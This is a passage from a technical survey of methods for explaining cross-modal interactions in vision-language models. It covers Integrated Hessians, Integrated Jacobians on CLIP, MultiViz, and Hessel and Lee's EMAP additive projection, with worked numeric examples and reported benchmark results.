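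The sizes of these scores are harder to interpret. The two interaction terms, Γ_12 and Γ_21, add up to −1, but the second difference is −2. Part of the interaction ends up in the features' own terms because Integrated Hessians moves both features together along a straight line from the reference to the input and evaluates no other points in the rectangle. Even for tv, which is pure interaction, each feature's own term is 0.25 and only half of the total goes to the pair.

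In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) analyze a similar function, x1 + x1x2², where five ninths of the interaction is counted in the single-feature terms. They propose measuring how much the score of one feature changes when another is added, with the first always present. For tv, adding v raises the Integrated Gradients score of t from 0 to 0.5, and adding t raises the score of v by the same amount. The two changes add up to 1, which is the second difference.

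Integrated Hessians has still been useful on text. In a sentiment classifier, "painfully" by itself made the prediction more negative, but in "painfully funny" it had a large positive interaction with "funny". Janizek and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with ten features and 20 known interactions. For interactions of the form tanh(x1 + x2), it found the largest ones faster than every other method they tried except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index. That index needs far more computation. They estimated that it would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

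### Why ReLU networks have no second derivatives

A network built only from linear layers and ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function. Within any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, the network is a single linear function, so its gradient is constant and its second derivatives are zero. The gradient changes only at the boundaries where a unit switches, and the second derivative doesn't exist there.

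The capped sum is such a function, since min(t + v, 1) = t + v − ReLU(t + v − 1). Its entire interaction of −1 comes from the crease t + v = 1. A program that approximates the integral by sampling points will almost surely miss the crease and return an interaction of zero.

Janizek and colleagues avoid this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(cx))/c, when they compute the explanation. The network needs no retraining. A larger c brings the curve closer to ReLU. In the capped sum, SoftPlus spreads the interaction over a band around the crease, where sampled points can fall. The second difference of the smoothed function is about −0.86 for c = 10 and −0.99 for c = 100, so a sharper curve is more faithful to the original network. But a sharper curve also narrows the band, so approximating the integral takes more points. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues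 prove an upper bound on the number of points needed, and this bound grows with the square of c.

Most current transformers are less affected, because they use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU and their attention layers multiply quantities that depend on the input.

### Integrated Jacobians for dual encoders

In a dual encoder such as CLIP, scoring pairs is much easier. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the second difference, with a sequence of padding tokens as t0 and a black image as v0. The model's score is f(t, v) = g(t)·h(v), where g is the text encoder and h the image encoder. (For cosine similarity, each encoder's last step is to scale its vector to length 1.) The mixed derivative for text feature i and image feature j is then

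∂²f/∂t_i∂v_j = Σ_k ∂g_k/∂t_i · ∂h_k/∂v_j,

where k runs over the entries of the two output vectors. This contains only first derivatives, so it works even if both encoders use ReLU.

Because neither encoder sees the other's input, the first factor depends only on t and the second only on v, and the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals. Each runs along a straight line from the reference to the input, as in Integrated Gradients. For the text encoder this gives the integrated Jacobian

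J^g_ki = ∫ ∂g_k(t0 + α(t − t0))/∂t_i dα, for α from 0 to 1,

and J^h_kj is the same for the image encoder. (A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.) The score for the pair is

A_ij = (t_i − t0_i)(v_j − v0_j) Σ_k J^g_ki J^h_kj.

These scores add up to D, apart from the error in approximating the integrals. For tv, Integrated Hessians gave the pair 0.5. This method gives it the full 1 because the two inputs move along separate paths and the calculation covers the whole rectangle.

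The separation also saves computation. Moeller and colleagues use 50 points on each path, so they differentiate each encoder 50 times. In a model with cross-attention, the mixed derivative at a point depends on both inputs. The second difference would still equal the double integral, but approximating that integral with the same number of points per path would take second derivatives at 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations of text and image.

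The result is easier to picture after adding up the features that belong to each word and each patch. Every word then has a vector, its contribution to the text encoder's output, and every patch has one for the image encoder. The score of a pair is the dot product of the two. Suppose "dog" contributes (0.8, −0.2) and "ball" contributes (−0.1, 0.6), while the patch with the dog contributes (1, 0) and the patch with the ball (0, 1):

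| | Patch with the dog | Patch with the ball |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| "ball" | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The four scores add up to 1.1, which is the dot product of the summed text vector (0.7, 0.4) and the summed image vector (1, 1). Adding the rows for the words in a phrase gives a heat map for that phrase, and adding the columns for a region shows which words it matched. The method can also compare two captions or two images, using the same encoder for both.

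Moeller and colleagues also treat the scores as a breakdown of the similarity f(t, v). This is justified only if the other three terms of the second difference, f(t, v0), f(t0, v) and f(t0, v0), are close to zero, meaning that the black image and the padding tokens have almost no similarity to the inputs or to each other. Suppose instead that a caption and image have a similarity of 0.30, the caption and the black image 0.18, the padding and the image 0.17, and the two references 0.16. The pair scores then add up to 0.11, not 0.30. Dropping the reference terms changes what the total means, but the pair scores and the heat map stay the same.

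Interaction-CAM, an earlier method that extends Grad-CAM to pairs, is a special case. Moeller and colleagues show that their formula reduces to it if both references are zero and each integral uses a single point, the input itself:

A_ij = t_i v_j Σ_k ∂g_k/∂t_i · ∂h_k/∂v_j.

A single point gives the crudest approximation, and it fails where an encoder saturates, just as the plain gradient fails for the capped sum.

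### Results on CLIP

Moeller and colleagues compared the method with Interaction-CAM, with dot products between the vectors of words and patches, and with InteractionLIME, which fits a simpler bilinear model to CLIP's scores on masked inputs. They had to reimplement InteractionLIME because its code wasn't available, and they found it sensitive to its settings. One test was the pointing game, on about 3,500 pairs of image and caption from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k. For each object, they made the map from the scores of the words that name it. In the deletion tests, they altered only one input at a time. The results for OpenAI's original CLIP model were:

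| Method | Pointing game, COCO | Pointing game, Flickr30k | Image deletion (lower is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.1% | 16.33 | 1.06 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 51.4% | 21.04 | 1.35 |
| Dot products of hidden vectors | 38.1% | 37.4% | 20.91 | 1.30 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 33.1% | 20.25 | 1.07 |
| Random order | – | – | 20.47 | 1.31 |

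Integrated Jacobians clearly outperform the other methods on images. Interaction-CAM finds the right object more than half the time on COCO, but it ranks patches slightly worse than random in the deletion test.

The advantage disappears on text. InteractionLIME performs about equally well for OpenAI's model and better for a model trained on the LAION dataset and fine-tuned on COCO, with 4.05 against 4.32 for text deletion. Moeller and colleagues suggest that sample size explains this. InteractionLIME fits its model to 1,000 masked inputs, which may be enough for a caption of about ten tokens but not for an image of about 200 patches.

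A separate group, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), later tested the method under the name XCLIP in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. They combined four pictures into one image and paired it with a text naming one to four of the objects. They then measured the share of the total score with the right sign, which is positive for a word and its own object and negative for a word and anything else. With four objects named, XCLIP reached 0.92, while the first-order method Grad-ECLIP reached 0.28, close to the random level of 0.25. A first-order map has only one score per patch, so it can't assign different objects to different words.

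XCLIP did poorly in their insertion and deletion tests, which removed words and patches together. They attribute this to the method leaving out the effects of single words and patches, as well as interactions within one modality, such as between "hot" and "dog" in a caption. XCLIP explains only the cross-modal part of the score, which isn't enough to predict what happens when arbitrary words and patches are removed.

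Moeller and colleagues also used the scores to study CLIP on COCO images with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once. The score between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score between the name and another object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, rising to 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. So a mismatch often lowers the similarity CLIP computes instead of leaving it unchanged.

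In a further test, the researchers replaced one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a plausible wrong one. The score between the object's name and the original object's box fell in 95.2% of cases. In a larger set of captions generated from templates, it fell in only 74.1%, although the overall similarity fell in 89.1%. This is good evidence that the scores respond to meaning, because every caption was an ordinary sentence rather than one with words blanked out.

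Pointing game scores depend on the model as well as the explanation method. With the same method, the LAION model scored 63.3% on COCO before fine-tuning and 83.2% after. It also matched some objects far better than others. On average, 92% of the positive score for "sheep" fell inside the sheep's box, but only 7% of the positive score for "snowboard" fell inside the snowboard's. About half of the worst failures in three models came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. In those scenes, the explanation could be faithful despite a low score, because the model may have learned to associate the word with the whole scene.

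The authors acknowledge that, for efficiency, they compute scores for the vectors in each encoder's second-to-last layer, not for the raw pixels and words. As with attention weights in later layers, a score for a patch's position therefore isn't strictly a score for that piece of the picture. The authors also don't regard the scores as guaranteed to be faithful, and they cite Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem as a reason for caution in inferring what would happen if an input changed.

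### Predicting where people look

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses integrated Jacobians to model a classic psycholinguistics experiment. In 1999, Altmann and Kamide showed people a scene with a boy, a cake and several toys while they listened to a sentence. When they heard "The boy will eat", people looked at the cake before it was mentioned, but when they heard "The boy will move", they didn't single out the cake, since the boy could move any of the objects.

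Shankar and colleagues used four CLIP models to score each sentence against the original 18 images. At each point in a sentence, they added up the scores of the words so far, set negative totals to zero, and compared the target object with the average of the others. In all four models, a verb like "eat" produced a significantly stronger preference for the target than a verb like "move" before the sentence named the object, but the difference was close to zero afterward. A baseline using only the text encoder showed a weak, non-significant trend in the same direction. The researchers excluded a fifth model because it gave the target a negative score as soon as the verb appeared.

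The authors caution that the result may reflect a learned association between "eat" and cake rather than a prediction from the whole sentence, though they note that the same is true of the human data. Later words may also have influenced the scores. The authors encoded each complete sentence once, relying on CLIP's text encoder to let a word attend only to earlier words. The vector for "eat" therefore can't contain "cake", but its score also depends on derivatives of the final sentence vector, which can depend on every word, including "cake". This probably affects the comparison between verbs less than it affects the scores themselves, because both versions of a sentence name the same object. Encoding each partial sentence separately would show whether the later words matter.

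### MultiViz

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, built second-order gradients into a visual tool for models of any design, including those with cross-attention. It explains a prediction in four stages:

1. Unimodal importance: which words or image regions matter by themselves, using first-order methods.
2. Cross-modal interactions: which parts of one modality interact with a chosen part of the other.
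3. Multimodal representations: what activates each feature in the model's second-last layer, both in the current example and in the examples from the dataset that activate it most.
4. Multimodal prediction: how those features combine into an answer, approximated by a linear model with few nonzero weights.

In the second stage, the user picks a word, such as "birds". MultiViz differentiates the model's output with respect to the word's embedding, adds up the entries of this gradient to get one number, and differentiates that number with respect to every pixel or image region. It then highlights the regions with the largest results. This takes two to three seconds, whereas DIME, which MultiViz also offers, may need up to 10,000 runs of the model.

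The method is fast because it evaluates the derivative only at the input, without a path or a reference. It can therefore miss the interaction in a saturated model like the capped sum, and in a ReLU network it can miss all interactions. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, Liang and colleagues found second-order gradients of exactly zero and concluded that its cross-modal interactions were negligible. They may be right, but a piecewise linear network would give zeros whatever its interactions. Adding up the entries of the gradient can also hide an interaction. If the output is v(e1 − e2), where e1 and e2 are two entries of a word's embedding, the mixed derivatives are +1 and −1 and cancel. And because the tool ranks regions by magnitude, it doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

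Liang and colleagues checked the highlighted regions on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about simple rendered shapes, using 52 phrases that each refer to one object. For MDETR, which answers 99.5% of the questions correctly, the right object ranked first in 55.8% of cases and in the top two in 80.7%. For an older model with 68.5% accuracy, the figures were 21.2% and 32.7%. On 20 photographs from Flickr30k, the method matched phrases to objects 44% of the time for a single-stream model called ViLT, compared with 34% for random matching. For CLIP, the figure was only 35%, because the gradients were scattered over the image. Moeller and colleagues got much better results on CLIP. They used a different test, but their results suggest that the scatter is at least partly due to the missing integration.

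### User studies of MultiViz

Liang and colleagues' main study asked whether the explanations help people predict what a model will answer, right or wrong. For each of three datasets, they divided 15 people with a background in science or engineering into five groups of three. Each group saw one more part of the tool than the last, and each person judged 20 examples. The share of correct predictions was:

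| What the group saw | VQA 2.0 (questions about photographs) | MM-IMDb (film genres) | CMU-MOSEI (sentiment in videos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimodal importance | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Also cross-modal interactions | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Also what activates key features in this example | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| Also similar examples from the dataset | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| Also the weights of the final prediction | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% |

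The full tool did best or equal best on every dataset, but the study provides little evidence about second-order gradients. On VQA 2.0, where adding cross-modal interactions helped most, the tool computed them with DIME. It used second-order gradients only for the other two datasets, where the gains were 3.7 and 5.0 points. The spread within those groups of three was between 7.6 and 17.6 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. No group saw the inputs without any explanation, so it is also hard to tell how much people could have guessed from the picture and question alone.

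In a second study, 15 people described what 12 features of the model LXMERT stood for. Those who saw only one example with its highlights rarely agreed (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.60 when they also saw other examples that activated the feature, and to 0.69 when those examples had highlights too.

In a third study, people sorted a model's mistakes into failures of perception, cross-modal interaction and final reasoning. For each dataset, five people used MultiViz, where they could request second-order gradients for any words they chose, and five saw only the input and the answers. Agreement on VQA 2.0 was 0.60 with the tool and 0.14 without it, and on CLEVR it was 0.67 and 0.05. Users on VQA 2.0 found the second-order gradients the most helpful way to judge whether the model had connected words with the right objects. Nobody knew the true cause of each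 mistake, so the study measured agreement, not accuracy, and a misleading picture shown to all five users could also make them agree.

Three people using MultiViz to examine LXMERT's mistakes noticed that two of the five features most active in those mistakes concerned colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of the examples where either the correct answer or its own was "blue". Liang and colleagues then searched the code and found that a widely used version of the model had a bug that swapped the red and blue channels of every image. The clue came from the third stage of MultiViz, which shows examples that activate each feature. The second-order gradients had shown no problem with how the model connected words and objects.

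## Projecting a model onto the nearest additive model

Hessel and Lee designed empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP) to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on cross-modal interactions. Second-order gradients can locate an interaction between a word and an image region, but they don't measure this dependence. EMAP replaces the model's scores on a dataset with those of the closest additive function, which amounts to an ensemble of a text-only and an image-only classifier. It then compares the accuracy of the original scores with that of the replacements. EMAP uses only the model's logits, so it works on any classifier, and it has no settings to tune.

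### Row mean plus column mean minus grand mean

Take a dataset of N texts, each with its own image. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every text with every image, including the mismatched pairs, and put the logits in an N × N table F. The entry F_ij is the logit for text i with image j, so the real pairs lie on the diagonal.
2. Compute the mean of each row, r_i, the mean of each column, c_j, and the mean of the whole table, m.
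3. Replace each logit with r_i + c_j − m.
4. Take the new logits on the diagonal and compute the accuracy from them in the usual way.

With several classes, each class has its own table. (Equation 3 in Hessel and Lee's paper prints a plus sign before the grand mean. Their Algorithm 1 subtracts it, which is correct.)

Suppose there are two texts and two images, and the logits are 3 and 1 for the first text and 2 and 0 for the second. The row means are 2 and 1, the column means are 2.5 and 0.5, and the grand mean is 1.5. The first entry becomes 2 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 3, whereas adding the grand mean instead of subtracting it would give 6. The other three entries are also unchanged because the table was already additive. Changing from the first image to the second lowers the logit by 2 for either text.

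If the logits are instead 4 and 0 for the first text and 0 and 4 for the second, every mean is 2, and every entry becomes 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. This model responds only to whether the text and image match, and the projection removes that response.

The projection removes F_ij − r_i − c_j + m from each entry, which is the second difference averaged over every choice of reference text and reference image in the dataset. The first entry of the second table has four such choices. One gives a second difference of 8, and the other three give 0 because they reuse the entry's own text or image. The average is 2, so the entry drops from 4 to 2. The analyst no longer has to choose a blank image, but the result now depends on which texts and images are in the dataset.

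### Functional ANOVA

Hessel and Lee adapted a method that Giles Hooker published in 2004 for finding additive structure in black-box functions. It rests on the functional ANOVA, a decomposition that goes back to Hoeffding in 1948. For two inputs it is

f(t, v) = m + a(t) + b(v) + c(t, v),

where m is the overall mean, a and b are the main effects of the text and the image, and c is the interaction. The main effects must each average to zero. The interaction must average to zero over the images for every text, and over the texts for every image.

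Without these conditions the split would be arbitrary. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that one can move effects freely between the main effects and the interaction without changing any prediction, so two models that look contradictory can be the same function. The product tv is an example. If t and v are independent bits that are each 1 half of the time, then

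tv = 1/4 + (t − 1/2)/2 + (v − 1/2)/2 + (t − 1/2)(v − 1/2).

The right side has two main effects, even though the left side looks like pure interaction. When the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Here each of the last three terms has a variance of 1/16, so only a third of the variance of tv is interaction in the ANOVA sense.

EMAP's table pairs every text with every image exactly once, which makes the inputs independent. The projection keeps m + a + b and discards c.

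### Why no additive table comes closer

Hessel and Lee prove that EMAP gives the unique best additive approximation in squared error. The task is to find a number a_i for each text and b_j for each image that minimise

½ Σ_i Σ_j (F_ij − a_i − b_j)².

The derivatives are zero when the errors sum to zero in every row and every column. The choice a_i = r_i − m and b_j = c_j satisfies this. The loss is convex, since its second derivative in any direction is a sum of squares, so this choice is a global minimum. The only other solutions add a constant to every a_i and subtract it from every b_j, which leaves the sums a_i + b_j unchanged. With several classes, the loss has a separate term for each class, and the same argument applies to each term.

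The result is optimal for the whole table, with mismatched pairs counting as much as real ones. If the sum ran over only the real pairs, the problem would be trivial, because setting a_i = F_ii and b_j = 0 reproduces the diagonal exactly for any model, as long as no text appears twice. EMAP needs the mismatched pairs because real pairs alone can't show whether a function is additive.

The proof also concerns logits and not accuracy. Another additive model may well answer more questions correctly than the projection does.

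### The additive part of a CLIP score

For a dual encoder one can work out the projection by hand. The score is F_ij = g_i·h_j, where g_i is the vector for text i and h_j the vector for image j. Write ḡ and h̄ for the mean text vector and the mean image vector. The row mean is g_i·h̄, the column mean is ḡ·h_j and the grand mean is ḡ·h̄, so the projection is

g_i·h̄ + ḡ·h_j − ḡ·h̄,

and the part it removes is (g_i − ḡ)·(h_j − h̄). This has the same form as the second difference for a dual encoder, with the mean vectors in place of the vectors for a blank text and a blank image.

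A dot product is therefore purely interactive only if both sets of vectors are centred on zero (or if every text has the same dot product with the mean image vector, and every image has the same dot product with the mean text vector). CLIP's vectors are not centred. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) used COCO photographs and captions to measure the ratio of the mean vector's length to the spread of the vectors around it, which was 0.94 for images and 1.03 for text. They measured this before CLIP scales each vector to length 1, but the scaling doesn't move the means to zero.

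In a small example, a text about a dog has the vector (3, 1) and a text about a cat (1, −1), while a photograph of a dog has (1, 1) and one of a cat (1, −1):

| | Photograph of a dog | Photograph of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog text, score | 4 | 2 |
| Dog text, projected score | 3 | 3 |
| Cat text, score | 0 | 2 |
| Cat text, projected score | 1 | 1 |

The additive part here is a preference for the dog text whatever the picture shows. In the original scores, this preference is strong enough to produce a tie on the cat photograph.

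Researchers who use CLIP for search call such preferences hubness, meaning that a few items score highly with almost every query. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that one existing correction amounts to adding one number per candidate item to the similarity scores, so it changes only the additive part. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) removes a similar bias between classes by subtracting the mean vector of each modality and rescaling. With prompts written for each dataset, the effect on unmodified CLIP's accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on a flower dataset to a gain of 4.1 points on satellite images. The additive part therefore affects CLIP's answers and sometimes improves them.

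The projected additive model can't match texts to images. For a given text, only the image term of the score varies, so every text ranks the images in the same order, and a search engine using these scores would return the same top image for every query.

### What happens to accuracy

Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on their synthetic dot-product task, which they knew required interactions. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 49.4% for a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel (a classifier that can multiply features together) and from 99.0% to 53.8% for the neural network. The linear model's accuracy didn't change because the model was already additive.

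They then tested LXMERT on two datasets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and GQA, whose designers had balanced the questions so that models that ignore one modality would do poorly. Projection lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% and 18.1%, respectively.

The accuracy that remains probably comes mostly from the question. LXMERT chooses from a fixed list of about 3,100 answers on VQA 2.0. In the projection, an image can only raise or lower each answer's score by a fixed amount, averaged over all the questions in the sample. A snowy picture may raise the scores of "snow" and "white", but it raises them by the same amount even when the question is how many people there are. Text-only models score 44.3% and 41.1% on the full test sets, about the same as the projection on GQA and somewhat more on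 VQA 2.0.

The main experiment used seven tasks built from social media posts, which nobody had balanced in this way. Three use Instagram posts and ask for the poster's intent or for the relation between caption and picture. Three use tweets, and one asks which of two Reddit posts was more popular. On each task, Hessel and Lee trained a linear model on image and text features, along with several interactive models, and projected the best of the latter:

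| Task | Measure | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its projection | Same label before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, intent | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 95.6% |
| Instagram, relation of meanings | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 95.9% |
| Instagram, literal overlap | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 97.4% |
| Twitter, role of the image | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 85.5% |
| Reddit, popularity | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 96.3% |
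| Twitter, sentiment (600 tweets) | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 98.0% |
| Twitter, sentiment (4,000 tweets) | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 96.7% |

(AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and F1 combines precision and recall. Both are on a scale up to 100.)

The score drops noticeably on only one task, which is to classify whether a tweet's picture shows what the text mentions and whether it adds any meaning. The projection lowered that score from 53.4 to 51.0, slightly below the linear model. Retraining the model with another random seed gave 53.2, so the loss looks larger than chance variation between runs. But the new seed changed 24.5% of the predicted labels, while the projection changed only 14.5%, so the individual tweets whose labels the projection changes are weak evidence about what the model needs in general. Hessel and Lee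 look at a few of these tweets, such as one showing a dog with painted eyebrows that is hard to make out without the caption, but avoid drawing conclusions from single cases.

### Beating an additive baseline

Before EMAP, researchers usually looked for interactions by comparing models. If a network with cross-modal attention beat a linear model, they credited at least part of the gain to interactions. This inference can be wrong. On the larger sentiment task, the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, but its projection, which has no interactions, kept 4.6 points of that gain.

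An additive model doesn't have to be linear. If sentiment depends on a combination of two words, a linear model over text features may miss that dependence, while a more flexible model can learn it without relating the text to the picture. Small gains can also come from a longer search for good training settings or from a lucky random seed.

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) found the same pattern with a different measure. It compared four ways of combining data to predict how long patients with a brain tumour survive. Cross-attention ranked pairs of patients correctly far more often than a plain feed-forward network (0.814 against 0.636), yet interactions made up a smaller share of its behaviour (3.0% against 4.8%). Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the better model's advantage clearly didn't come from relying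 more on interactions.

Comparisons are more informative if they change one thing at a time. *Separating Module Gain From Transport Plan Contribution in Audio-Visual Dynamic Facial Expression* (2026) uses one fusion module with a fixed number of parameters and varies only the rule that routes information between sound and video. Any gain therefore can't come from a bigger module, but it might not come from a cross-modal interaction either.

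Hessel and Lee recommend that authors report five results: a constant predictor, the best single-modality models, the best additive model, the best interactive model, and the interactive model's additive projection. They don't think reviewers should reject a new task because current models gain nothing from interactions on it. The projection describes particular models on a particular dataset, and they think it reveals no more about what the task requires than comparing models does.

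They offer three hypotheses for why the projections performed so well. The first is that these tasks don't need complex reasoning across modalities. That can't explain any gap in performance between the models and people. Even an additive model that matches people on a fixed dataset may fail once someone adds well-chosen examples. They suggest estimating how well people would do "additively", which they admit is hard.

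The second explanation is that networks need a great many examples to learn interactions. Six of the seven datasets have about 4,000 pairs or fewer, which is consistent with this. But the Reddit dataset has 87,200 pairs, and the projection lowered the score there by only 0.1 points.

The third is that the single-modality encoders were too weak to supply anything worth combining. This seems the easiest to test now, by repeating the experiments with newer encoders.

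### Interactions that cost no accuracy

It is tempting to read the table of seven tasks as showing that six of the models were nearly additive functions. That doesn't follow. Consider a model that should answer yes only if both the text and the image have some property, as when a harmless caption becomes an insult next to one particular picture. Its logits are −4, −4, −4 and 4:

| | Image without the property | Image with the property |
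|---|---|---|
| Text without it, logit | −4 | −4 |
| Text without it, projected logit | −6 | −2 |
| Text with it, logit | −4 | 4 |
| Text with it, projected logit | −2 | 2 |

The projection preserves all four signs, so the accuracy doesn't change. Yet the second difference is 4 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 8, the same as in the earlier table, where the projection set every entry to 2. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a logit falls, and thresholding a sum is enough to compute AND.

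Hessel and Lee's analysis of logical functions also suggests that EMAP should detect complicated logic better than simple conjunctions. With one bit of text and one bit of image, an additive model can correctly classify every input for 14 of the 16 possible functions, all except XOR and its negation. To answer a sceptic who might conclude that most interesting functions are additive, they sampled over five million random logical circuits with three bits per modality. Additive models could fit none of them perfectly.

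A worked example in their appendix illustrates how much interaction can go unnoticed. The logits for three texts and three images are:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

For the real pairs on the diagonal, the projection changes −1.3, 3.0 and 0.7 to −0.8, 2.1 and 0.5. No predicted label changes, but the interaction accounts for about 34% of the variance in the table. This share is worth reporting alongside the accuracy, and computing it requires no extra model runs or correct labels.

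In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024) found that trained networks can combine modalities heavily yet lose little accuracy when projected onto an additive model. They compared EMAP, which makes this projection, with InterSHAP, an index that masks whole modalities and reports interactions as a percentage of the model's behaviour. On data that required XOR across modalities, the two measures agreed, as projection lowered F1 by 43.5 points and InterSHAP was 98%. On data with random labels, projection lowered F1 by only 0.6 points, although InterSHAP was 57.8%. The network had almost no accuracy to lose on these labels, even if it combined its inputs heavily. On data where both modalities carried the same information, F1 fell by 1.8 points and InterSHAP was 38.6%. The InterSHAP percentages may be somewhat inflated because they were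 computed from probabilities, and converting logits to probabilities can itself create interactions.

An overall score can also miss interactions that matter mainly for rare classes. In the same paper, a network that identified blood cell types from RNA and protein data lost no performance under EMAP. According to InterSHAP, the network depended largely on interactions for the two rarest types, which made up only 460 of 7,132 cells.

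A loss of accuracy is safer evidence of an interaction, but it doesn't show what kind of interaction it is. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) describe a model that matches the colours and shapes named in a question but ignores their positions. They report that EMAP attributes about 60% of this model's predictive power to interactions.

### Pairs that never occur

With 500 examples, 249,500 of the 250,000 entries in the table are mismatched pairs. The row and column means therefore come almost entirely from the model's outputs on inputs that may never have appeared in its training data.

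Statisticians have criticised this practice for years. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines methods that shuffle or average over features while ignoring the dependence between them, including partial dependence functions such as EMAP's row and column means. EMAP itself builds on Hooker's earlier work. In the paper's example, shuffling either sex or pregnancy status makes a model predict outcomes for pregnant men. In simulations with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made random forests and neural networks seem to rely more on those two than on three others with the same true effect, because these models extrapolated badly to feature combinations absent from the data. Linear models still ranked the features correctly.

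The same thing can happen with EMAP. Suppose the data contain only beach captions with beach photographs and city captions with city photographs. One model gives a logit of 4 to matched pairs and 0 to mismatched pairs. Another gives 4 to every pair. Their outputs are identical on the data, but EMAP lowers the first model's logits to 2 and leaves the second's at 4.

Hessel and Lee average over all images for each text, following Friedman and Hooker, who argued for this approach. Averaging only over images that plausibly go with the text would reduce extrapolation, but it would also give the text credit for the effect of the picture, because the average for a beach caption would run over beach photographs. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) notes that treating dependent inputs as independent may separate direct from indirect effects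 but does not remove the extrapolation.

Newer work on dependent inputs doesn't yet solve the problem for images and captions. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) show how to compute the decomposition when inputs are dependent, but they assume a probability density that never gets close to zero, which fails when some image-caption pairs don't occur. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose alternatives that limit or eliminate extrapolation. Using conditional versions here would require a good model of which images go with which texts.

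If accuracy falls under EMAP, odd behaviour on mismatched pairs may be part of the cause. This objection is weaker if the labels stay the same. When N is 500, a real pair's own logit contributes only about 0.4% of its projected value, and the rest comes from other pairs, mostly mismatched. Erratic responses to those pairs would be unlikely to reproduce over 95% of the labels. The six social media results are therefore fairly robust to this objection, though not to the one about conjunctions.

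### Cost and current models

The number of runs grows with the square of the dataset's size. A dual encoder avoids this growth because it encodes each text and each image only once. A model that feeds stored features into a small fusion network can repeat only the fusion step. With cross-attention, every combination of a text and an image needs a full run, so the 87,200 Reddit pairs would take 7.6 billion runs. Hessel and Lee recommend projecting only the evaluation set and, where that is still too large, averaging over random samples of 500 pairs. Their LXMERT results on VQA 2.0 and GQA each use 15 such samples, or 3.75 million combinations.

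Estimating each mean from a limited number of partners requires fewer model runs. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026), which studies models that combine images with tables, keeps one modality fixed and draws the other at random 256 times. For 10,000 examples, that takes 2.56 million runs per modality instead of 100 million. However, the paper scores each draw separately instead of averaging the logits, and never adds the two modalities' contributions together. It treats any advantage of the full model over these single-modality estimates as confirming an interaction, but an additive model that uses both modalities would have the same advantage. The comparison therefore needs EMAP's last step, which sums the two means.

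For vision-language models that write their answers, the harder problem is that EMAP needs the same set of outputs for every image-question pair. The logits of the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions form a fixed set, but the letters mean different things in different questions. The column mean for an image would average the logit of "B" over questions in which B stands for "three", "a bicycle" and "to the left". The image term would then contain little except the model's general bias toward certain letters, and the projection would be close to a text-only model however the network uses the image. Yes-or-no questions, such as those in POPE, avoid this because the column mean measures the model's tendency to say yes about a given image, whatever the question.

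## Local surrogate models fitted around one input

EMAP measures how much a model's accuracy on a dataset depends on interactions, but it doesn't show which words and image regions mattered for one answer. To find out, an analyst can hide random parts of a single input many times, record the model's outputs, and fit a much simpler model, called a local surrogate, to them. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

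### LIME on an image and a question

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They applied it to texts and to images separately. For an image with a question, the steps are:

1. Split the question into words and the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A vector z has a 1 for each part that is visible and a 0 for each part that is hidden.
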